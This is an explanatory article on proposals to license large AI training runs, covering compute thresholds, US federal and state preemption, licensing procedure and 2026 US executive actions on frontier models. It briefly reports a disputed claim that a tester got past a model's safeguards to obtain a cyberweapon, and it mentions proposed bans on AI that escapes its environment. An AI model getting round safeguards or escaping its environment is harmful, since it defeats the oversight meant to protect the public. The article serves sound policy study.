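# Central licensing of large AI training runs, and resistance from regions, localities and companies

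## Training runs, licences and levels of government

A training licence is official permission that a company would need before starting the computation that produces a large AI model. Under most proposals, one national authority would grant licences, and only the largest models would require them, on the theory that these are the most likely to bring new dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. No country is known to have had such a requirement in force on 5 December 2026. Governments instead use a mixture of reporting duties, safety reviews, export controls on chips, and ordinary planning law for the buildings where the computation happens. National, regional and local bodies each control different parts of this mixture, which is why a proposal to centralise it meets resistance from several sources.

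### The size of a training run

An AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them. The computer feeds the model data, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations in that process. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

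Training compute, the total number of operations used in training, is easy to confuse with the speed of the machine. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; operations per second would then be the car's speed. One Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, so a week at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

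A developer can estimate the total before the run begins, from the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D):

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, explain where the 6 comes from. For each token, passing forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the texts, which is small unless the model trains mainly on very long ones.

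Training a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) on 2 × 10^13 tokens (20 trillion) requires 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

How long that takes depends on the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed near 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation between 20% and 60%. At 40%, each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and 100,000 chips sustain 4 × 10^19. At that speed, the run would take 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. It would take 69 days at 20% utilisation and 23 days at 60%.

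N counts only the parameters that are active for each token, and many models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its run would need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Two models of the same advertised size can therefore fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold. The estimate is also approximate. The European Commission (2025) accepts an error of 30% either way in its guidelines on general-purpose models. With all its parameters active, the example model could therefore need anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP, which could put it above or below the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's since-revoked 2023 order on AI.

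### Why the largest runs are easy to find

A single H100 at 40% utilisation would need about 9,500 years for the example run. Meta used 16,384 of them to train its Llama 3.1 405B model, and that cluster would need seven months. Leading runs usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, so a developer who wants to finish within four needs roughly 29,000 chips. (Newer chips are faster, which brings the number down, but developers have tended to spend the gain on bigger runs.)

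These chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to put them close together in very large single installations, although the work of serving a finished model to users spreads well over many smaller sites. xAI's site in Memphis had 100,000 H100s by July 2024. A building like that needs a large grid connection and heavy cooling equipment, and it is hard to hide from the utility or the neighbours.

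Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that because frontier AI relies on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure", a government can concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies in the world. Many steps in making chips depend on one to three firms, whereas each category of internationally controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government could therefore enforce its rules by denying chips to companies that refuse oversight. Compute also appeals to regulators because it can be estimated before the model exists, whereas a test for dangerous abilities can only be run once there is a model.

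Even so, training compute is not a good measure of danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match the example model with a sixteenth of the compute, about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Refinements after the main run can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. Some specialised models in biology or chemistry may be dangerous at a tiny fraction of the size. Belfield concedes that the approach loses much of its appeal if developers learn to spread training over many distant sites, or if more compute stops increasing capability.

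Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter, and that regulators should then study the model more closely to decide what precautions it needs. This suggests using compute to decide who must apply for a licence, though it is a much weaker basis for deciding whom to refuse.

### From voluntary review to ban

Legal control over a training run comes in degrees. The useful question to ask of each is what happens if the authority does nothing.

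| Form of control | What the developer must do | If the authority stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | Nothing, though it may submit a model for testing | The run goes ahead |
| Notification | Tell the authority about the run or the model | The run goes ahead |
| Audit | Let an independent examiner check its practices | The run goes ahead, with penalties possible later |
| Licence | Apply, supply evidence of safety, and wait | The run does not start |
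| Ban | Refrain | The run does not start, and no official can allow it |

The biggest change comes between audit and licence. Under a licence, the developer must justify starting a run, whereas before that point the government had to justify stopping it, and delay becomes the regulator's easiest option.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes American aviation, drug and nuclear regulation as models for AI. In aviation, the government approves the design of an aircraft and separately approves the manufacture of copies. An American drug company that wants to begin human trials files its plan with the Food and Drug Administration and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects, a requirement stricter than notification but somewhat weaker than a licence. Belfield expects AI rules to tighten gradually, with companies first giving notice of a run, later submitting a structured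 argument that it is acceptably safe, and eventually waiting for approval, as is already required for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

A government can also reach a higher step without legislation. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers ask the government to assess an unreleased model, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The same month the administration used export controls against two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that this turned the voluntary scheme into de facto licensing, meaning a process that companies treat as compulsory because refusal carries a penalty. The label describes the incentives reasonably well, but the approval concerned the release of existing models, and nobody had needed permission to train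 them.

### Training, release and site

A company that wants to build and sell a very large model could depend on three separate permissions. A training licence would let it start the run, and a release approval would let it offer the finished model to users. A site permit lets someone, often a different company, build the data centre or connect it to power and water. Some proposals include more licences. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes three for AI models, including the training licence but not counting site permits.

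Permission to build a data centre, to train a large model and to release it are separate, and having one does not grant the others. The owner of a fully permitted data centre could lack permission to train large models there but still earn money by running existing models for customers. A developer with a training licence and no building could rent chips in another county or country. A release approval requirement does not constrain a company that keeps its model for internal use, or one whose model is stolen halfway through training. This gap is a large part of the case for acting before release. It also makes it important to check what triggers a law's obligations, since the EU's AI Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

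Higher levels of government tend to hold authority over AI models, because a model and its harms can spread anywhere and a region that forbids a training run may only push it across the border. Proposals for training licences therefore nearly always name a national agency, and national governments (or, in Europe, the EU) conduct most reviews of finished models. Site permits tend to come from lower levels, because the noise, water use and power lines are local. In the United States, a city or county normally controls zoning and a state commission oversees the electricity utilities, while the federal government mostly handles environmental statutes, federal land and interstate power lines.

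There are exceptions in both directions. California and New York have passed their own laws on developers of frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability yet reached. A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would take decisions about sites away from local governments by pausing AI data centres nationally until Congress passes safeguards.

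### Federalism and preemption

In a federal country, the constitution divides authority between the national and regional governments, and the regional governments do not get theirs from the national one. American states, for example, can legislate on business, safety and land use without federal approval. But a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption.

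Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that no state may enforce rules on a given subject. If the statute is silent, a court may still find preemption, but the question can take years to litigate. The court could find that nobody can obey both the state and federal laws, that the state law obstructs the federal one, or that Congress has regulated the field so thoroughly that it left no room for states.

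Preemption also varies in how much state law it displaces. Suppose a state requires audits for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and Congress then requires them only above 10^26. Under floor preemption, the federal rule is a minimum, so the stricter state rule stays in force and a developer with a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP must still have it audited. If the federal rule is also a ceiling, it displaces the state rule, and neither government requires an audit of that run.

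Preemption and licensing are separate choices, though people often treat them as one. Congress could create a national training licence and let states add their own conditions, or it could override state law and put very little in its place. The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 lean toward the second option. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes their aim as a light-touch national law that displaces existing and future state rules. The president cannot do this alone, because an executive order does not repeal state statutes. One issued in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.

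*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats states as valuable places to try new policies, but it also calls harmonisation between jurisdictions critical to keeping compliance costs down. Requiring fifty different licences for one training run would be absurd, but a single federal rule leaves nothing to fall back on if Congress gets it wrong.

A preemption clause displaces state law only on the subject it covers. Even if Congress displaced every state law on AI models, a county could still refuse to rezone land for a data centre. To change that, Congress would need to pass a separate statute on siting, which might include backstop authority, a national power to approve a project after a state has refused it or failed to decide.

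An EU regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state and overrides conflicting national law, while national and local authorities still decide on planning permission. China is a unitary state, so its provinces exercise powers that the central government delegates and can take back.

### The law on 5 December 2026

The United States, the EU and China do not require a licence to begin a training run, though it is hard to confirm that no country elsewhere does.

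American federal law does not require a licence for large training runs. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, but the idea then lost support. A CSIS analysis that runs through June 2026 compares nine frameworks, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice and voluntary company commitments. The frameworks converge on risk assessment, risk mitigation and published safety plans. Illinois goes furthest of the recent state laws by requiring third-party evaluation, which is an audit rather than a licence.

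The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that developers must notify the Commission when developing a model with systemic risk, the EU AI Act's category for the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies and require them to withdraw a model from the market. However, developers do not need its consent before starting a training run.

Washington and Beijing both issue licences for activities closely related to large training runs, but not for the runs themselves. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes American rules of 19 November that require licences for exporting advanced chips to large data centres that serve companies based in China. Such a rule can deprive a foreign training run of hardware without anyone assessing the run. In October, China proposed restricting exports of the weights (the trained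 parameters) and source code of its most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must already register such exports while the draft is under discussion. Both Chinese measures cover the export of models. China's existing approvals for AI services apply at release, when a company offers a service to the public.

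The nearest thing to a training licence in the United States is a bill introduced by Sanders and Casar. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency has rules and model reviews in place. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reads the bill as creating a permit system in practice, with the agency free to decide what counts as "advanced". In November, after Democrats won a majority in the incoming Congress, it was still unclear whether the party's moderates would support the bill.

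## How a licence to train would work

Training licences exist only as proposals, most of which leave out much of the procedure. The most detailed, Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), adapts to AI the process by which the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft designs. The other proposals are useful mainly for their thresholds and for how they differ on what a developer would need permission to do.

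### The proposals and their thresholds

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, distinguished a licence to release a model widely from a licence to develop it, and noted that a government could attach either licence to the company or to the activity. They did not set a threshold. They thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023, and wanted it only where evidence pointed to a risk of large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate.

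Two months later Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for legislation, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies would need a licence from an independent oversight body to develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The licence would apply to the company, and the outline does not require a licensed developer to seek new approval before each training run.

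ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes the lowest threshold, requiring a training licence for anyone planning to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A compute licence would cover data centres and cloud providers with capacity above 10^17 operations a second, and an application licence would cover developers who build products on a licensed model. The data-centre threshold is so low that a hundred H100s reach it at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need nearly eight years to perform 10^25 operations. ControlAI would therefore license many data centres that are far too small for a licensable training run, in order to track chips and customers.

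Belfield would start the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and expects notification requirements to develop into approval of individual training runs. The threshold would rise over time so that it only ever covers a few leading systems, and a second decision would follow when a system is released.

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, a much milder proposal than their earlier outline. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The duty would apply to anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", so it would begin before the model exists, but developers would not need to wait for approval before training. Developers who did not take part would be forbidden to deploy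 the model, which means giving anyone outside the company access to it.

S. 2938 would make testing compulsory and ban developers who refuse it from releasing their models. The department would test each model and write a report, but a developer could still release a model that did badly. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model would have to meet safety criteria before release, although the bill's text contains no pass mark. The bill would also require the department to recommend licensing requirements to Congress within 360 days of enactment.

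Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill while the White House was warning that regulation could hamper competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). The bill was referred to committee the day it was introduced and had not moved as of June 2026, according to Legisletter's tracking page *S. 2938*. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

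The table applies each threshold to the example from the previous section, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Proposal | Trigger | What needs permission | The example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | No figure | The release, and possibly development | Probably needs a licence |
| 2023 framework | No figure; GPT-4 is the example | The developer | Needs a licensed developer; about 6 times GPT-4's compute |
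| Salvador | 10^26 FLOP | The run, then the release | Needs approval; 1.2 times the threshold |
| Belfield | 10^26 FLOP, rising over time | The run, then the release | Needs approval unless the line has risen |
| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP | The developer's planned run, with separate licences for data centres and applications | Needs a licence; 12 times the threshold |
| S. 2938 | 10^26 operations | The release, on condition of taking part in tests | Can start without approval; 1.2 times the threshold |

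Training the version of the model that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the four proposals that set a numerical threshold, only ControlAI's would cover it.

It is hard to count the models now above either threshold, because developers seldom publish their training compute. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Belfield's figure, was above the lower threshold in 2023. Salvador wrote in August 2024 that no model had yet passed 10^26 FLOP and that training compute was growing more than fourfold a year. If it kept growing fourfold a year, the largest runs now, three years after GPT-4, would use 64 times as much compute, or about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, well above both thresholds.

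*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them require an authority's approval before training, and two license developers or users.

### The application

Suppose a developer wants to do the example run over 35 days on 100,000 H100s. Under Salvador's scheme, it first reports the planned compute to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. The total includes fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a model to a particular role. At 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the project is above the threshold and needs a Training Authorization. The agency could also call in a project for review if it is slightly below the threshold or has an unusual design. A board of officials and independent machine-learning experts then handles the case.

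The application describes the model's architecture, training data and intended uses. It includes a timetable with the number of operations at each stage. It also names the data centres and shows that they are secure enough for a model that thieves would want to steal. It lists safety measures, which must cope with abilities somewhat beyond those the developer expects. The developer must also predict how the model will perform at several points during training, with a margin of error for each prediction, which is the most unusual part of the application.

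The board can verify some of this by inspection, because the data centre, access rules and shutdown procedure already exist. The predictions are much harder to judge. Developers can use scaling laws to forecast a model's average error fairly well from its size and data, but a particular ability may appear suddenly, and Salvador acknowledges that the available methods may miss it. If the board finds the forecasts unreasonable, it is unlikely to approve the run.

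Salvador relies partly on incentives to get developers to forecast honestly. A developer that forecasts too high has to pay for security it does not need, and one that forecasts too low risks being forced to pause partway through training.

The other proposals describe less paperwork. ControlAI wants a detailed plan for reducing risks, including shutdown procedures. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a development licence could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new run. Belfield would have developers report their security, and points to the research organisation RAND's scale from SL1 to SL5. At SL3, a company could probably stop a criminal syndicate or a malicious employee. No company met that level in 2024, so a regulator that required it then would have had to refuse every applicant.

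The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), a draft bill from an advocacy group, would base permits on audits by independent private firms. The government would then need to hire fewer experts, though still enough to notice a bad audit.

### During the run

Salvador's authorization sets the design, the timetable, the total compute and the sites. Once training starts, inspectors check that the developer is keeping to these terms. The developer regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, and tests it. If the results fall outside the predicted range, the developer has to revise its forecasts, and the agency can demand stronger security.

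The board can also force a pause. Salvador gives the example of a model that matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training and is still likely to improve substantially. In the example run, that point would come on about day 12, after 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

A licence could instead grant permission in instalments. Keep the Future Human, an online essay, describes chips that perform a fixed amount of training or inference (running a finished model) and then stop until the authority renews permission. The authority would depend less on a forecast made before the run started, but it would have to make each decision very quickly. If it divided the example run into ten equal parts, each would last three and a half days, and 100,000 chips would stand idle whenever a decision was late.

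ControlAI also proposes limits on the models themselves, which would apply even below the compute threshold. Developers could not build AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, escapes its designated environment, or improves other AI systems. Read literally, the last limit would cover a coding assistant that helps write training software for its successor, so a regulator would have to narrow it.

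The proposals give regulators very different powers to stop a run. ControlAI's board could order developers to shut down dangerous models. In a version of the scheme that ControlAI wrote for international readers, the regulator could revoke licences, delete systems and prosecute developers who break the prohibitions. Belfield would halt runs that do not meet the standards and possibly penalise the data centre as well as the developer.

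S. 2938 contains no power to stop a run. A developer who refused to take part in testing would owe at least $1 million a day, or $35 million over the example run. Salvador projected in 2024 that a single run would cost $1 billion by 2027, so a developer might well treat the minimum fine as a business expense. The ban on release would hurt the developer more, unless it planned to keep the model for itself.

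### From training to release

During the weeks of training, Salvador's agency would write the requirements the finished model must meet before release, and the developer would plan a test for each one. After training, the developer would run the tests and the agency would verify the results. A model that passed would receive a release approval with conditions on its use and continuing duties to monitor it.

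The hard part is writing the requirements. Aviation rules are exact. For example, from 400 feet above the runway, a two-engine airliner must have an available climb gradient of at least 1.2%. AI has no comparable list. Salvador does not offer one, and suggests that early versions of the requirements may have to rely on broad principles until regulators know more. A developer could therefore spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an approved run before learning exactly what the model must do to reach customers.

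### Refusal and appeal

The 2023 framework, ControlAI's scheme and S. 2938 provide no appeal against the authority's decision and set no deadline for it. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, would partly fill this gap by letting a developer ask a federal court to review a final refusal. The court would check whether the agency had followed the law and given reasons that the evidence supported. If not, the court would normally send the application back for a new decision rather than grant the licence itself.

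An agency faces more obstacles when it withdraws an existing licence. The same act generally requires it to give the company written notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless public safety requires faster action. An agency would surely invoke that exception to stop a run it considered dangerous.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts are unlikely to strike down an approval scheme for unfair procedure. They still advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to, and from when, because the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure protects only existing entitlements. They also expect such a scheme to survive a free-speech challenge. However, Congress would have to create it. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* also concludes that comprehensive licensing would probably need substantial new legislation.

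Mark and Scher's larger worry is that administrative procedure is too slow for AI. A court might take a year to overturn the refusal of the example run. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed to train a given model every nine months, anyone could by then match the planned model with about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is below Salvador's threshold, so the developer could win its appeal and no longer need the licence.

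ControlAI hopes to get prompt decisions by funding the regulator from fees, like those the Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies. The fees would pay for more reviewers, but they would also make the regulator's budget depend on the industry, which adds to the risk of regulatory capture.

### The case for acting before training

Lawsuits and fines come after the harm. They work reasonably well when money can compensate the victims and the company has enough to pay them. A company whose model helped someone start a pandemic could not pay for the damage. Because it can lose no more than it owns, the threat of being sued deters too little in the cases that worry supporters of licensing.

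Governments have usually waited for a disaster before regulating. Mark and Scher cite the Federal Aviation Administration, which the United States created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Salvador cites a 1937 liquid medicine that killed more than 100 people. The manufacturer had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. Congress then required companies to provide evidence that new drugs were safe before selling them. Mark and Scher doubt that society could learn this way from an AI system more capable than people, because society might not get a second chance.

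These precedents support approval before a product reaches the public, but they do not by themselves justify a licence before training, because a company could finish the model, test it and keep it off the market if it turned out to be dangerous. Requiring a licence to train is justified only if there is a serious risk before release.

Anderljung and colleagues point to theft and internal use, which a release approval cannot prevent. Staff and outside testers work with new models before release, and a company may keep a model to itself and sell the inventions it produces. S. 2938 would still require such a company to take part in testing, but the bill's ban on deployment would not apply, because nobody outside the company has access to the model.

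Control at this stage also has precedents, though fewer. American developers need a special certificate before they test experimental aircraft, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, pass a security assessment and accept inspections.

A government could require strong security and incident reports without making anybody wait for permission. With a licence, the authority also checks the security before there is a model to steal. This seems to be the best justification for a licence, since an inspector can examine a building and its access controls in advance. The case for refusing a run because of what the model might be able to do is weaker. Supporters of early control stress that dangerous abilities can appear without warning. That is a good reason to worry about a run, but it also means that the forecasts in an application may be wrong. Tests at checkpoints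 help because the authority can then act on the abilities of an actual model.

Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulating too early could lock in poor standards, burden safety research and strengthen established companies. Salvador thinks a first version might require approval only before release, with the training licence added later, when models have become more attractive to thieves.

### Compute as the trigger

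All of the numerical proposals use training compute to decide who must apply, but researchers disagree about whether they should. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, finds three positions in the literature. Some researchers favour compute thresholds if lawmakers design them well, others would avoid them as a poor proxy for risk, and a third group would use them only alongside more direct measures.

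*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker, one of the sceptics, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Bommasani and colleagues add that different kinds of model, such as text and image models, need vastly different amounts of compute. A single compute threshold therefore cannot suit them all, and it does not account for how people later use a model, which has a large effect on the harm it can do.

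*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as an indirect but practical measure, partly because tests for dangerous abilities miss failures that nobody thought to test for. These tests also can't be done before a model is trained, so the main alternative trigger for a licence is the size of the company. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), some rules use revenue or spending, but a revenue threshold would miss a new company with rich investors and no sales. Bommasani and colleagues found thresholds based on the developer generally undesirable.

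Fixed thresholds also become outdated, and how they should change depends on their purpose. President Biden's order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. To catch models of the same ability three years later, a regulator would have had to lower it to about 6 × 10^24, if algorithms improved at the pace assumed above. To keep catching only the largest runs, the regulator would have had to raise it to about 6 × 10^27, if training compute grew fourfold a year. These two thresholds differ by a factor of about a thousand. Legislators who want to control a particular level of danger therefore now need a very different rule from those who want to watch the few companies at the frontier, even though one threshold suited both in 2023.

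The proposals differ on who could change the threshold. ControlAI would leave it to an expert board, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also proposes letting regulators revise it quickly. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution of Congress became law. This would protect developers from an agency that keeps expanding its own authority, but it would probably also leave the threshold out of date for years.

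A further objection concerns computation used after the main run. Initial training has become less important relative to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, and to test-time compute, the computation a finished model uses to produce an answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses this shift as an example of how a sensible proxy can go wrong. A law can count reinforcement learning towards the total, as Salvador does with all fine-tuning. Test-time compute is harder to include because it has no fixed total, since the developer or a customer can use more of it on a difficult problem long after the authority has approved the training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing threshold rules and found that none attaches a duty to inference.

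Later modifications cause a similar problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. For the example model, that is less than 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, far below every threshold in the table. Whether the modified model needs new permission depends on whether the law also counts the original training. S. 2938 would cover anyone who substantially modifies a model above its threshold. Under ControlAI's application licence, a change that significantly increases the model's abilities would require a new review, and other changes would be approved automatically.

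A training licence therefore cannot be the only control, because part of what makes a model dangerous may be added after the approved run. This is less of a problem if compute is used only as a first filter, since a developer that can carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP has the money and hardware to build something powerful.

Lowering the threshold to catch smaller dangerous models would cover more developers and make the rule harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitoring known facilities and tracking new chips would remain workable as dangerous abilities come to need less compute. They think finding hidden facilities would eventually become intractable, because a small one looks much like any other building. Developers can also spread training across several sites, which makes a run harder to detect.

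## How the United States controls frontier models without a licensing law

No American statute requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. During 2026, the Trump administration nevertheless used an executive order, a letter under export law, a request to OpenAI and a voluntary accord to gain considerable influence over when the most capable models are released to the public. Two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the Secure AI Act, would write some of these powers into law, but neither has passed.

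### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House began looking for a way to examine such models before release. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cites a Politico report that he had planned to sign a 90-day version on 21 May but abruptly rejected it.

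The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model still in development would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no timetable for the wider release that follows.

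This trigger differs from the compute thresholds in most licensing proposals. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP might not be covered, while a smaller one that is very good at breaking into computers could be. A model dangerous only in biology would not meet the definition.

The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for either development or release. The president probably gave up little by including this disclaimer, because a president needs statutory authority to require permits from private companies. An article in Just Security, an online legal journal, notes that the order invokes no such statute and predicts that courts would quickly have blocked a mandatory scheme. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a company has little recourse under it if a review takes longer than 30 days.

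Anthropic and OpenAI had already voluntarily agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major models for testing before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the new scheme could miss something if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short. It also warns that keeping sensitive details about many models in one set of federal systems would make those systems an attractive target for hackers.

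### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration used a much stronger power. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5, a model the company had released only days before, and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company was instructed to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality.

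The department's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. Officials can privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department had previously used such a letter to block sales of advanced chips to China. The regulations also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

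It is doubtful whether answering a foreign customer's prompt is an export, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the customer receives only the model's answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that in 2016 the department declined to treat potential access to a technology as a release of it, and has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The letter also covered foreigners of nearly every kind, although the provision it relied on concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China.

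The department could answer that access gradually gives the technology away, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the replies, a practice called distillation. The essay disputes this argument because the deemed-export rule leaves out compiled software, even though engineers can reconstruct its source code with a lot of work.

Rozenshtein was less critical and called the government's legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. He too doubted that remote use is an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it.

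The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when it refused. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow technique that exposed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. Neither side has published enough to settle the disagreement.

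On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic first had to agree to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The controls had lasted 18 days, although Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the government had given partial permission for Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

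The company Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in federal court on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, and no court is known to have ruled on the export question. Another developer could therefore receive a similar letter at any time.

### GPT-5.6 and the confidential framework

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" in a public post. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

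The administration is not known to have backed this request with a legal order, and it did not need one if OpenAI believed that refusing could bring a letter like the one Anthropic received. Lee (2026) writes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that he had wondered since 12 June whether the administration was singling out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The GPT-5.6 case convinced him that it was not.

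The agencies finished the review framework by their deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) asked which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. It is not known to have been published since.

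There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since developers could train models to pass a published test. It is much harder to justify secrecy about deadlines, coverage or how a company can contest a decision. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House had given some companies a preview but largely left out developers of open-source models. A small developer that has not seen the rules cannot plan a release around them. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for publication in September.

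### The September accord

On 29 September the president and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

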